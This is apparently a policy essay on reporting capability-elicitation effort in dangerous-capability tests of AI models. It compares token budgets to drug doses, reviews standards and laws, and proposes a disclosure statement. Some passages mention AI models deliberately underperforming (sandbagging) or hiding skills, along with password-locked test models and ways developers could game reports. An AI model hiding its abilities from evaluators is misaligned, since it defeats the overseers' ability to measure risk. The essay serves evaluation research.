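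Reviewers can also use what they know about the researchers. If an experienced trials unit ran a large study and published it in a journal with a strict word limit, reviewers may answer "probably yes" when asked whether the randomisation was sound, even if the paper omits the details. They should answer "no information" only when any guess would be unreasonable.

This caution is needed because a poor report does not prove that the trial was poor. The researchers may have run the trial correctly but lacked the space to describe it fully, or put the details in a separate protocol. But Hopewell and colleagues note that incomplete reporting may be associated with biased estimates of a treatment's effect, so an omission is still a reason for some doubt.

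An AI reviewer can reason in the same way. When a developer reports a low score without disclosing its elicitation effort, assuming the test was cursory could overstate the danger, and assuming it was thorough could understate it. The reviewer should choose an estimate in between, as in the earlier example with invented numbers. The developer's record can shift that estimate, as the trials unit's record does.

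But RoB 2 would not catch every unsuitable dose, because it covers departures from the planned treatment more than whether the plan was fair. A trial that planned 20 mg of haloperidol and gave 20 mg could receive a "low risk" rating, and reviewers would have to consider the dose separately. An AI audit that only checked whether testers had followed their own plan would likewise miss flaws in the plan itself.

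### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI test result is hard to interpret without the token budget, just as a drug trial result is hard to interpret without the dose. "Haloperidol caused more tremor" could describe patients on 5 mg or 25 mg, and "the model failed the hacking test" could describe runs of 2.5 million or 100 million tokens.

A test for dangerous capabilities that uses too little elicitation effort, though, is more like a company checking its own drug for side effects at a quarter of the dose patients will take. Unlike in the haloperidol trials, the result can mislead even when no rival drug is treated unfairly.

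Readers can also learn more from a stated dose than from a stated token budget. Hugenholtz and colleagues could compare doses with official ranges, and researchers can often measure where a higher dose stops helping. According to *Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, aripiprazole reaches nearly its full effect at about 10 mg a day, a third of the maximum recommended dose. AI evaluators have no official token budget, and in AISI's study many scores were still rising at the largest budget. Readers therefore learn much more from a stated budget if the report also shows how the score changed as the budget grew.

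A bigger difference is that drug researchers decide on a dose in advance, whereas elicitation is an open-ended search. This matters less for reporting, because many haloperidol protocols also let doctors choose within a wide range, such as 5 to 20 mg, and the papers then gave the average dose. Testers could likewise state beforehand how many staff hours they will spend and when they will stop, and afterwards list what they tried. But while a fully reported trial of 10 mg shows fairly directly what 10 mg does, even a full report of elicitation gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may find a better scaffold a month later.

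Elicitation may have more in common with psychotherapy or an exercise programme than with a pill. Candy and colleagues observe that such treatments have several components, that it may be unclear which ones work, and that the effect can depend on who delivers them. Elicitation has the same problems, since it combines prompts, tools and the skill of testers. Treatments of this kind are also the ones whose descriptions have hardly improved. Only 8% of the trials of preparation for surgery reported the provider's background and training, so AI developers may find it similarly hard to get useful accounts of their testers' skill.

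AI models also change much faster than drugs. The 2006 review by Hugenholtz and colleagues covered trials going back to 1988 and was still useful, because doctors still prescribed haloperidol and the official doses had not changed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. If developers had 12 months to post their methods, many reports would arrive after a newer model had replaced the one they described. Late reports would still have some value for models with downloadable weights, and for conclusions that a developer carries over to its next model, as Anthropic did from Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5.5.

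Medicine offers the least guidance on secrecy. Publishing the prompts and training examples that brought out a model's knowledge of weapons might help someone do harm, whereas publishing a dose of haloperidol does not. The risk comes mainly from those prompts and examples. An attacker learns little from the number of attempts, the token budget, the staff hours or whether the testers used fine-tuning, and these details would help a reader judge a low score even on their own. AI needs its own arrangements for the prompts and examples, such as STREAM's option of having an outside party vouch for what a developer withholds.

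Disclosure could make findings easier to check in AI than it has in medicine. To find out whether a trial used too much haloperidol, researchers have to recruit new patients and treat them for weeks. An outsider who suspects that a token budget was too small can rerun the test in days, at about $10 per run in AISI's cyber tests, if the model and the tasks are available.

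## What existing standards and laws ask evaluators to state

Several organisations have written rules that cover elicitation, though few would require a developer to publish its token budget. The rules contain three kinds of duty: to elicit well, to tell a regulator how it was done, and to tell the public how it was done. A developer that spends three months on scaffolds and fine-tuning but discloses only a score meets only the first. Only a duty to tell the public lets outside readers estimate the elicitation gap themselves.

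### STREAM's elicitation criteria

STREAM, a voluntary standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, is the most specific about what a published report should contain. It is written for developers and the evaluators they hire, and its first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. Three of its 28 criteria concern elicitation. The table shows what each requires for partial and full credit.

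| Criterion | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the testers used, whether any matched the released model, and whether each had full or reduced safeguards | An estimate of the difference in ability, if nobody tested the released version |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether testers tried to bypass them | How rigorous those attempts were, or why there were none; how far refusals affected the test |
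| Methods | How testers prompted the model and sampled its answers; any tools, scaffold or fine-tuning | How they designed the prompts, with examples if possible; the fine-tuning data; limits on tokens or time; sampling settings such as temperature |

A report could meet STREAM's minimum for methods by stating that the model reasoned step by step, had web search and a simple scaffold, and was scored on the best of five answers. Readers would still not know whether each answer could use 16,000 tokens or 16 million. Token limits matter a lot in long hacking exercises, so a version of STREAM for cybersecurity should probably make disclosing them part of the minimum. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to that field.

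Staff time is less prominent in STREAM's criteria. They give hours worked as an example of how to show that attempts to bypass safeguards were rigorous, but do not list hours among the details needed for methods. The fictional report on Apex 2.7 includes hours anyway. Six researchers worked full-time on elicitation for eight weeks, red-team specialists added 120 hours and outside experts added 40, for a total of about 2,080 hours assuming a 40-hour week. A reader could use that total to compare the testers with a group of attackers, as Redwood Research recommends.

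STREAM's model performance criteria also require developers to report results under major variations in the test, such as different tools or safeguards, or to state that they tried none. Changing only how testers sample the answers usually doesn't count as a major variation. The reported results help readers judge elicitation by showing whether the score had begun to level off.

STREAM lets developers omit sensitive details from a model report if they give them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes a statement from that party. A developer could withhold a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safeguards) or training examples about pathogens this way. It must still publish every relevant elicitation detail that is not sensitive. This matters because readers would learn less from an outsider's assurance that elicitation was "rigorous" than from the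 number of attempts and the token limit.

STREAM rates only the reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using its scores to judge whether a model is safe. They expected to revise the standard as testing methods improved, but version 1 was still current in October 2025, when Reed and colleagues used it for their audit.

### Guidance from British and American institutes

The AI Security Institute wrote its elicitation protocol as a checklist for its own researchers. It covers setting a baseline, running a pilot study, trying every prompting technique that might raise a score, keeping test answers out of the tuning data, and fixing egregious failures. Researchers must report positive and negative results to colleagues in a common format, partly so that nobody repeats work that has already failed.

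That internal record would be very useful to outside readers, because a list of five scaffolds that did not help is evidence that the testers were close to the model's limit. But the protocol does not require testers to publish it. The institute has released the checklist and encourages others to adopt it. It treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as norms that are still developing.

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft called AI 800-2, which was open for public comment until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as a set of voluntary practices, mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In July, an international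 guidance document that builds on AI 800-2 still linked to the January draft.

That guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which the United States belongs. The guidance explains that AI 800-2 uses the term "performance optimisation" for what most of the field calls capability elicitation. It also refers evaluators to the draft for more detail on sampling settings, reasoning effort and scaffold design for agents.

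The draft covers only automated benchmarks, and NIST is preparing separate guidance for other kinds of test. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST opened another draft, SP 2400-801, for comment from 24 November 2026 until 22 February. Uplift studies measure how much an AI system improves what people can do. Elicitation is harder to describe in such a study because the result depends on the participants' skill at using the model as well as on the setup the testers gave them.

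### The international network's rules for tuning a test

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance on 23 July, after members met in Seoul. This non-binding guidance addresses third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests, so it does not directly cover developers' own danger tests.

It defines elicitation as bringing out a model's abilities to the level the evaluator's question requires, which need not be the highest possible level. It warns against missing an ability and against overfitting, in which testers tune a prompt too closely to the questions whose results they report.

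Overfitting can raise a score considerably. Suppose a model answers half of all questions of some kind correctly whatever the prompt, and a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions. By chance alone, the scores will typically vary by about five points around 50%. If they vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 59%. A tester who reported that score would overstate the model's ability by about nine points.

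To prevent this, METR's procedure keeps two separate sets of tasks, and the network recommends three separate sets of questions:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, which testers use to try things by hand and see how the model behaves.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, on which they compare prompts, settings and other choices.
- An evaluation set, typically the remaining 20–30%, which they do not look at until tuning is over and which supplies the reported score.

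In the example, the tester would choose the prompt that scored best on the tuning set and then run it on unseen questions, where it would score about 50% again.

Setting aside questions for exploration and tuning makes the final score less precise. If a benchmark has 100 questions and the tester keeps 24 for the evaluation set, a score of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 20 points, compared with 10 if all 100 were used. A developer could not use a score of 50% on 24 questions to show that a model was below a 60% threshold. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions in the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions, testers could tune on 200 and still have about 800 for the final score, which would give a margin of about 3.5 points.

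The network also tells evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded, and why they chose the final ones. For each change, they should note the reason and the effect on the results. Without this record, a report might state that the model had a command line and a budget of five million tokens, but readers couldn't tell whether the testers chose that setup after comparing twelve others or used the first one that ran.

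According to the network, these records let others judge whether the final test was fair. The guidance does not specify whether evaluators should publish them in full. But under the guidance, evaluators should report reasoning effort alongside the results, and document how many times they ran each question, which company hosted the model, whether safeguards were on, and any jailbreaks they tried.

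Tests of agents are largely outside the document's scope, although many of its practices apply to them. The network notes that these tests raise further questions about scaffolds and reliability, and it refers readers to other sources for those questions and for the effect of larger token budgets. The guidance is therefore least detailed on the tests where budgets have made the biggest difference. It also does not specify which practices an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

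### What evaluators may withhold

*What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), from Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, recommends transparency by default. The guidance applies to developers, governments, outside testers and academics, and is part of a series of posts by members of the same network.

The post says evaluators should state, at a minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on how to interpret the results, and any conflicts of interest. It lists the model version, temperature and prompts as examples of settings. It does not name tools, token budgets or fine-tuning, but these are plainly covered by its request for any other setting that could affect the results. Evaluators who report only the named examples could leave out much of what a reader needs.

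ISED's advice about purpose is also relevant to elicitation. Evaluators should say whether a result describes a user who asks once or one who rephrases the same request hundreds of times, as a criminal might. If a report gives only a first-attempt score and states that the score concerns ordinary users, readers know not to treat it as a limit on what a persistent attacker could get.

The post identifies three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with dangerous contents, insights from adversarial testing that could help an attacker, and test questions that developers might later use for training. It also distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and oversight organisations, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need full details of a weakness to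 fix it.

These tiers suit elicitation well. If testers found that 300 training examples restore a model's knowledge of a dangerous laboratory technique, they could publish the number of examples, an outline of the training method and the change in score. They could give the examples themselves to a government institute and show the developer everything. Under ISED, evaluators who withhold jailbreaks should still describe the setup in general terms. Unlike STREAM, ISED does not require a statement from the trusted body, so readers of the public version may not know whether anyone has checked the withheld material.

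### Proposals from academic researchers

Gringras and Salahshoor designed VERSIO-AI, a checklist for research papers. Version 1.2 has 13 items based on what they call the configuration surface, the choices that affect a model's score. In their analysis, these include the reasoning mode, tools, scaffold, sampling temperature and prompt. They released the checklist as a candidate for comment, to be used alone or added to an existing medical checklist.

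The VERSIO-AI paper argues that existing reporting standards leave a gap. Medicine already has AI versions of its reporting standards for randomised trials, prediction models and diagnostic tests, but none covers the most common kind of AI evaluation, in which researchers give an existing language model a set of practical tasks. VERSIO-AI would apply, for example, to a paper that tests whether a chatbot can interpret contracts.

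The checklist is not binding by itself. Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journal editors and reviewers enforce it, and that funders make grants conditional on it. They also want funders to provide access to models through developers' APIs. That access would help with elicitation itself, since a researcher who can afford only the free version of a chatbot may have no control over its settings.

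*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the conditions under which evaluators work. It recommends that every evaluation report state who the auditors were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. This information could go in a separate document or in an ordinary model report. The proposal is based on a review of 25 papers and interviews with ten experts.

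The item on resources covers computing power, time and funding, which most of the other texts barely mention. It also covers whether the auditors could examine the model's internal workings and whether safeguards were on. An outside team that has three days and cannot fine-tune the model may do excellent work and still miss a capability that someone who stole the weights could elicit. Staufer and colleagues refer auditors to guidance for each type of test for details of the method, so an audit card would complement a checklist such as STREAM.

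Staufer and colleagues also say that auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and limitations, and describe what would make the finding obsolete, such as further fine-tuning or changes to the system's components. An auditor could specify, for example, that a rule-out claim lapses once someone releases a scaffold that raises scores on similar tasks by ten points. None of the other voluntary texts deals as directly with improvements in elicitation after a test.

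### The EU Code of Practice

Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, company policies and other governance frameworks, and found that most gave little guidance on how to report an evaluation. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in final form in July 2025, is more demanding. Its Safety and Security chapter is for companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta declined.

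The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means the score should reflect the model and not a fault in the test, carry over to real conditions, and come out much the same if someone repeats the work. The appendix also requires elicitation to be at least state of the art, with techniques that reduce the risk of both under-elicitation and sandbagging. It gives extra inference compute, scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning as examples.

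Companies must match the elicitation that relevant attackers could realistically carry out, and the tools and scaffolds that people are expected to use with the model. They must also give their evaluators enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that would artificially lower a score. METR recommended repairing such spurious failures as good practice in 2024, and these requirements make it a commitment.

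The Code asks companies to match attackers, which is closer to Google DeepMind's position than to that of researchers who think testers must outperform attackers. It also has companies build a safety margin into their risk thresholds, partly to cover under-elicitation, but gives no method for setting its size.

The chapter also requires companies to send a regulator, the EU's AI Office, a document that the Code calls a Model Report. This is separate from the model report or system card they publish. It must describe how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how they elicited the model, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, which officials could check for spurious failures. However, the Code does not list what a description of elicitation must contain, so a company might describe its prompts and tools but omit its token budget unless the AI Office asked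 for it.

The duty to tell the public is much weaker. Companies have to publish a summary of the Model Report only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive material and need only describe the results at a high level. A scientist advising another government would therefore not know how hard a company tried to elicit the model's capabilities, even though an AI Office official could know this exactly.

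The Code likewise calls for companies to give independent evaluators appropriate access to their models but leaves unclear what counts as appropriate in practice. Restricted access limits elicitation, because an outside team that cannot switch off safeguards or fine-tune the model can test only some of what an attacker might do.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU AI Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to keep documentation of the evaluations. Companies can use the Code to show that they comply, and those that have not signed must show it some other way. The duties began in August 2025. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August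 2027 to comply.

### California and New York

Two American state laws require reporting on risk but set no standard for elicitation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A summary that gave a score and a conclusion but no token budget could apparently satisfy this requirement.

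The law may still apply to elicitation indirectly. If a developer promises in its framework to test models with the resources an attacker would have, it has to keep that promise, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers a reason to promise less. The framework must also explain how the developer takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice, so voluntary guidance such as NIST's could gain some influence.

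SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. If a developer's staff get 64% with a good scaffold, and the company publishes only the 47% from a basic one as evidence that the model is safe, that might well count as misleading. A company that never tried the better scaffold could more easily claim good faith, although its readers would be just as badly informed.

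New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came closer to a rule on elicitation in the version legislators passed in June 2025. That version required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. Nobody can replicate a test without knowing the prompt, tools, scaffold and budget, so this would have required developers to record elicitation, though not to publish it. They would also have had to describe how they tested whether more computing power or other software could make a model more dangerous. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, which has no equivalent provisions. It takes effect in January 2027.

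Both states' laws and the EU Code also cover models that a company uses internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that all three require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them, and proposes one format to satisfy all three. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A report published only at launch comes too late to inform anyone about the risks during that period.

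### The texts compared

| Text | Addressed to | What it asks about elicitation | Kind of duty | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, version 1 | Developers and the evaluators they hire | Versions, safeguards and methods; token limits and prompt design for full credit | Tell the public | No |
| AI Security Institute's protocol | Its own researchers | Baselines, pilot studies, repair of failures, internal record of negative results | Elicit well | No |
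| NIST's AI 800-2 draft | Technical staff who test AI | "Performance optimisation", including settings and scaffolds | Elicit well and report | No |
| International Network's guidance | Third-party evaluators | Separate tuning and evaluation sets, record of discarded settings, reasoning effort | Elicit well and report | No |
| ISED's guidance | All evaluators | Version, prompts and other settings; sensitive details for trusted bodies only | Tell the public | No |
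| VERSIO-AI, version 1.2 | Authors of research papers | Choices that affect the score, such as reasoning mode, tools and prompt | Tell the public | Only if a journal or funder requires it |
| Audit Cards | Auditors and developers | Access, computing power, time and funding | Tell readers of the audit | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models | State-of-the-art elicitation that matches attackers; a description of how it was done | Elicit well, tell the regulator, publish a summary if necessary | Voluntary, but supports a binding law |
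| SB 53 | Largest developers | Nothing specific; summaries of risk assessments | Tell the public and the state | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Largest developers | Plans and risk reports; the 2025 bill also required replicable test records | Tell the public and the state | From January 2027 |

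## Should every report have to state its elicitation effort?

Under the existing rules, most published scores come without a public account of how hard the testers tried. A simple remedy would be to require a short statement of elicitation effort in every report that uses a test to draw a conclusion about a model's abilities. Testers would still be free to choose how much elicitation to do.

### A specimen statement

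Suppose a developer tests a hypothetical model, Heron 4, on 60 tasks that involve breaking into simulated computer networks. Heron solves 21 of them (35%), and the developer concludes that it is below the 50% danger threshold. The statement published with the score might look like this.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Model version | Heron 4, final version before release |
| Safeguards | Off; the model refused 4 of 600 attempts, which count as failures |
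| Scaffold and tools | A public command-line scaffold with Python, a debugger and a network scanner; no web access |
| Tokens per attempt | Up to 20 million; 31% of failed attempts reached the limit |
| Attempts | Ten per task; a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeded |
| Fine-tuning | 400 worked solutions to other hacking exercises |
| Staff time | Five engineers for four weeks, about 800 hours |
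| Tried and dropped | Two other scaffolds (1 and 6 points lower); a second model as reviewer (no gain) |
| Was the score still rising? | Yes: 25% at 5 million tokens, 30% at 10 million, 35% at 20 million |
| Actor matched | A criminal group of five skilled people with one month and $50,000 for computing |

The statement takes fewer than 200 words, and it gives a reader good reason to doubt the developer's conclusion. Heron's score rose by five points with each doubling of the token budget, and would reach 50% at 160 million tokens per attempt if that trend continued. AISI paid less than $60 for its most expensive cyber run at 50 million tokens, so at similar prices, ten attempts of 160 million tokens each would cost at most about $2,000 of the imagined criminals' $50,000. The engineers matched the group's working hours but not the number of tokens it could afford. The score might level off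 before 50%, but the reader now knows to ask for a test with a larger token budget.

The last item is easy to leave out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company's policy only 50% for elicitation because the policy listed methods such as fine-tuning and tools without connecting them to what attackers might do. Without the last item in Heron's statement, a reader could not tell that 20 million tokens was too few.

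Most research papers could use a shorter statement. Gringras and Salahshoor's checklist has three core items: the exact model version, the kind of AI capability the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences. That would be too little for a rule-out claim, because the three items don't cover tools or tokens. ISED recommends disclosure in proportion to a system's risk and potential impact, which would justify the full statement for tests of dangerous capabilities and the short one for most other papers.

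### Secrets that could help attackers or competitors

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) discusses the danger that details a developer shares privately with outside testers will leak. Fine-tuning data and ways around safeguards could help attackers, and the design of a scaffold may be valuable intellectual property. Publishing these details would be even riskier.

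The specimen avoids most of this risk. It gives the number of training examples but not their content, and it uses a public scaffold, which McCaslin and colleagues allow testers to identify by name alone. Attackers could learn from the token curve that a larger budget helps, but AISI has already published the same finding about real models.

The objection that disclosure would reveal commercial secrets is harder to dismiss. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* says that developers can safely share elicitation techniques, and that their tests for dangerous capabilities used quite basic ones. That may no longer be true. Changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points, so a competitor might well learn from a list of what a developer tried and dropped. A developer could describe these techniques in general terms and show the details to an outside body.

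### Staff hours, box-ticking and outdated forms

Staff hours show how long testers worked, but not how skilled they were. In Google's rerun of Meta's hacking tests, one extra sentence in the prompt nearly tripled a small model's score. A novice might work for a month without thinking of that sentence, which an expert might find in ten minutes. Charnock and colleagues equate longer testing periods with more expert hours, which assumes that staffing stays the same. Hours are still useful for spotting very low effort, because 20 hours of work can't plausibly represent five attackers working for a month. Results from settings that testers tried and dropped are better evidence of skill.

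A form can also invite box-ticking. McCaslin and colleagues listed avoiding superficial compliance as the first of four design goals for STREAM. They removed items of doubtful value and replaced vague questions with specific ones. For example, they preferred to ask whether somebody had independently reviewed the answer key rather than how the developer had built the test. Five people then used a near-final draft to score two model reports, and the team clarified the wording in response. By the same logic, an effort statement should require entries as specific as "400 worked solutions to other hacking exercises" and not accept "extensive fine-tuning".

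ISED warns that overly rigid formats can encourage gaming. A developer could truthfully report a limit of 100 million tokens even if its scaffold stopped every run at the first answer, after perhaps 200,000 tokens. The specimen guards against this by giving the share of failed attempts that reached the limit. A developer could also pad its list of dropped settings with trivial rewordings of one prompt, which would be harder to detect. Publishing a random sample of transcripts, as *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests, would help outsiders catch both tricks.

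Forms also go out of date, so someone has to keep revising them. OpenAI notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, but current models use tools and keep track of information over many steps. A form from the chatbot period might have covered the prompt and the temperature but not the scaffold. Gringras and Salahshoor opened their checklist to comments for 60 days and already expect to change the item on sampling. Frequent changes would make reports from different years harder to compare, so it would be sensible to keep a few core items fixed and revise the rest.

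### The cost to small evaluators

Testing the best models thoroughly is expensive. Gringras and Salahshoor worry that research on them could be limited to a few well-funded laboratories with close ties to industry, while independent groups test older models through free accounts.

Poorly funded groups could meet a disclosure requirement without spending more on elicitation, and evaluation software can record many of the settings automatically. But the requirement could hurt them indirectly if journal editors reject papers that report one attempt without tools, even when that was the right test for the question. For example, a study of what patients get from a free chatbot should use the chatbot as it comes. Editors should therefore judge whether the effort supports the claim, which Gringras and Salahshoor want peer reviewers to check. They also propose funded access to models, which might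 help, but they have not estimated how much.

### Effort does not prove that testers reached the ceiling

Even a complete statement cannot prove that testers reached the limit of a model's abilities. But a failed attempt to elicit a danger still has some value as evidence, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* provides a way to calculate it. Let q₁ be the chance that the testers' procedure succeeds on a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds on an acceptably safe one. If the procedure fails, a reader should multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by

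(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

If an elicitation campaign succeeds on a dangerous model 90% of the time (q₁) and on a safer model 10% of the time (q₀), one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts can provide much weaker evidence. If each prompt elicits a harmful answer from a dangerous model one time in a thousand, and from a safer model half as often, testers need about 4,400 harmless answers in a row to get the same evidence. If a procedure is equally likely to succeed on either model, a failure provides no evidence about whether the model is dangerous, however high the procedure's success rate.

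Testers can estimate q₁ by running their procedure on a model they know has the ability, which is called a positive control. They can't get q₁ from a list of settings. They could use the password-locked models described earlier. If they recovered the hidden skill in nine of ten such models without the password, q₁ would be roughly 90% for models of that kind. It might be lower for a model that was hiding a skill for its own reasons. A developer could add the result to its statement, where it would probably be more informative than the staff hours.

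### Confidential disclosure

Developers can also disclose their methods privately to an outside body, which then vouches for them. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the abilities it had measured were not misleading. Sato, who worked on the report, listed details of the checklist among the redactions from the public version, but said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

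For its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a version without safeguards, access to the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness, and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication.

METR could therefore judge the elicitation much better than a reader of any public statement. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, knowing that the developer could object to what METR wrote. METR disclosed that arrangement, as any outside body should. It would also help if such bodies stated exactly which materials they saw and what they checked.

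A bare assurance is much weaker. For example, Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI told METR its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A reader can't learn anything about either side's token budget from this. Confidential disclosure is therefore best kept for dangerous prompts and training examples.

### Independent testers with more access and time

Outside testers can also do the elicitation themselves, and they sometimes get much better performance from a model. Stein-Perlman cites a case where the gap between Anthropic's elicitation and METR's was far larger than the improvement from Claude Sonnet 3.6 to 3.7.

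What outsiders can find depends on their access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Its answers and reasoning, a version without refusal training, and the option to switch off filters | Brief assurances about results and elicitation | At least 20 |
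| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over sampling, and the probabilities of possible next words | Detailed descriptions of methods | At least 20 |
| AL3 | Its internal workings | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 |

Some testers get no time before a model's release or less than a week, while others get more than 20 working days. The EU Code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had only one week, and SecureBio had less than three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually lack the time to build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests.

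Longer testing periods take up the developer's staff time and can delay a release, and the model may change before testing ends. Deeper access also makes leaks more likely. Charnock and colleagues suggest adopting precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, on-site reading rooms and a dedicated liaison. They think leading developers could provide AL2 now. AL3 is more speculative, since as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluators who had tested a closed model with that much access.

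Independence does not guarantee high effort, so outsiders' low scores need an effort statement as much as the developer's do.

### Safety margins

A developer could leave out the details and add a margin to every score instead. With a margin of 20 points, Heron's 35% would become 55%, and the developer could no longer rule out the danger.

It is hard to choose how large the margin should be. Switching between two good scaffolds for software work usually changes a score by a few points. But Stein-Perlman describes a Google DeepMind test of AI research skills on which the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. A margin large enough for that case would make almost every rule-out claim impossible, while a margin of 20 points would have left most of the gap uncovered. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* warns that the gap between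 decent and excellent elicitation can be large and unpredictable, and concludes that developers basically have to use the core techniques whatever their margin.

The margin may also have to cover progress between rounds of testing. Google DeepMind planned a safety buffer for this, and aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and every three months of fine-tuning. A developer that uses its whole buffer for future progress has nothing left to cover weak elicitation. A sensible margin therefore depends on how hard the testers tried, and outsiders can't check whether a margin is sensible without a statement of that effort.

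### Compulsory score-against-compute curves

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores at a range of token budgets instead of just one. The high-budget end of the resulting curve indicates what a well-funded attacker could do, and the low-budget end indicates how little someone would need to spend to do minor harm. In Heron's case, the curve cast more doubt on the developer's conclusion than any other item.

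Plotting a curve of scores against budget takes little extra work once testers have made the long runs, because they can read the scores at smaller budgets from the same records. The long runs may be expensive, though. A curve can also flatten merely because of a time limit or a cap on turns, and it does not show what a better scaffold or fine-tuning would add. It would be reasonable to require curves for long tasks with tools, where budgets have affected scores most, and to make them optional for short question-and-answer tests.

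### The public-benchmark check

*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests an easy check for developers that want to keep their scaffolds secret. The team that runs the danger tests also runs the same model on a public benchmark, such as a set of software repairs, where other people's scaffolds provide a known score. If the model scores 60% with a public scaffold but 45% with the team's secret one, the team is clearly failing to elicit some of the model's ability, and it may be doing so in its danger tests too. If the model scores 62% with the secret scaffold, outsiders have some evidence that the team is competent without learning how the scaffold works.

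The developer could instead run the danger test with the best public scaffold and publish both scores. This comparison is more direct because it uses the tasks that matter. By similar reasoning, METR (2024) lets testers choose a version of a model or scaffold because it did best on a relevant benchmark.

Elicitation skill on one kind of task may not carry over to another, just as OpenCode suited a small Qwen model on office tasks but not on software repairs. A team that is good at coding benchmarks may know little about eliciting biology capabilities. The developer also has a commercial reason to try harder on the public benchmark, so the team should use the same token budget and similar staff time for both. With those conditions, the check seems well worth requiring, because it tests elicitation skill, which staff hours don't measure.

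### Problems that need better testing

Disclosing elicitation effort shows readers how hard the testers tried and exposes unequal comparisons. It also gives outsiders the details they need to repeat a test with one thing changed. It might encourage developers to try harder, because they would be embarrassed to report "one attempt, no tools" beside a major safety claim.

Stating the elicitation effort can't supply the missing result. Had readers known that Google DeepMind's 0.15 came from single attempts, they could have discounted it, but they could not have known that several attempts would give 0.72 until someone did the calculation. Only better testing can address a model that deliberately underperforms, tasks that don't resemble the real danger, and software faults that nobody has noticed. An honest statement could even make a poor test look rigorous, if readers took a long list of settings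 as proof of quality.

### How to treat a finding without a statement

Suppose a scientific panel advising a government has only Heron's score of 35% and the developer's conclusion. The panel should not discard the score just because the report leaves out part of the setup. In the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, only 1.18% of papers disclosed every applicable part, so excluding the rest would leave almost nothing to read.

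The panel can instead record the score as a lower bound: "Heron solved at least 35% of the tasks, under conditions the developer did not state." This wording makes it harder for later readers to turn the result into a claim that Heron can't hack. The panel should still check for leaked answers or tuning on the test questions, which could make even the 35% too high.

The panel should also give the rule-out claim less weight, because a low score is much weaker evidence when nobody knows how thorough the test was. How much this matters depends on the test. A score of 2% on short medical questions is fairly safe to accept, but a score of 35% on long hacking tasks is not if the threshold is 50%.

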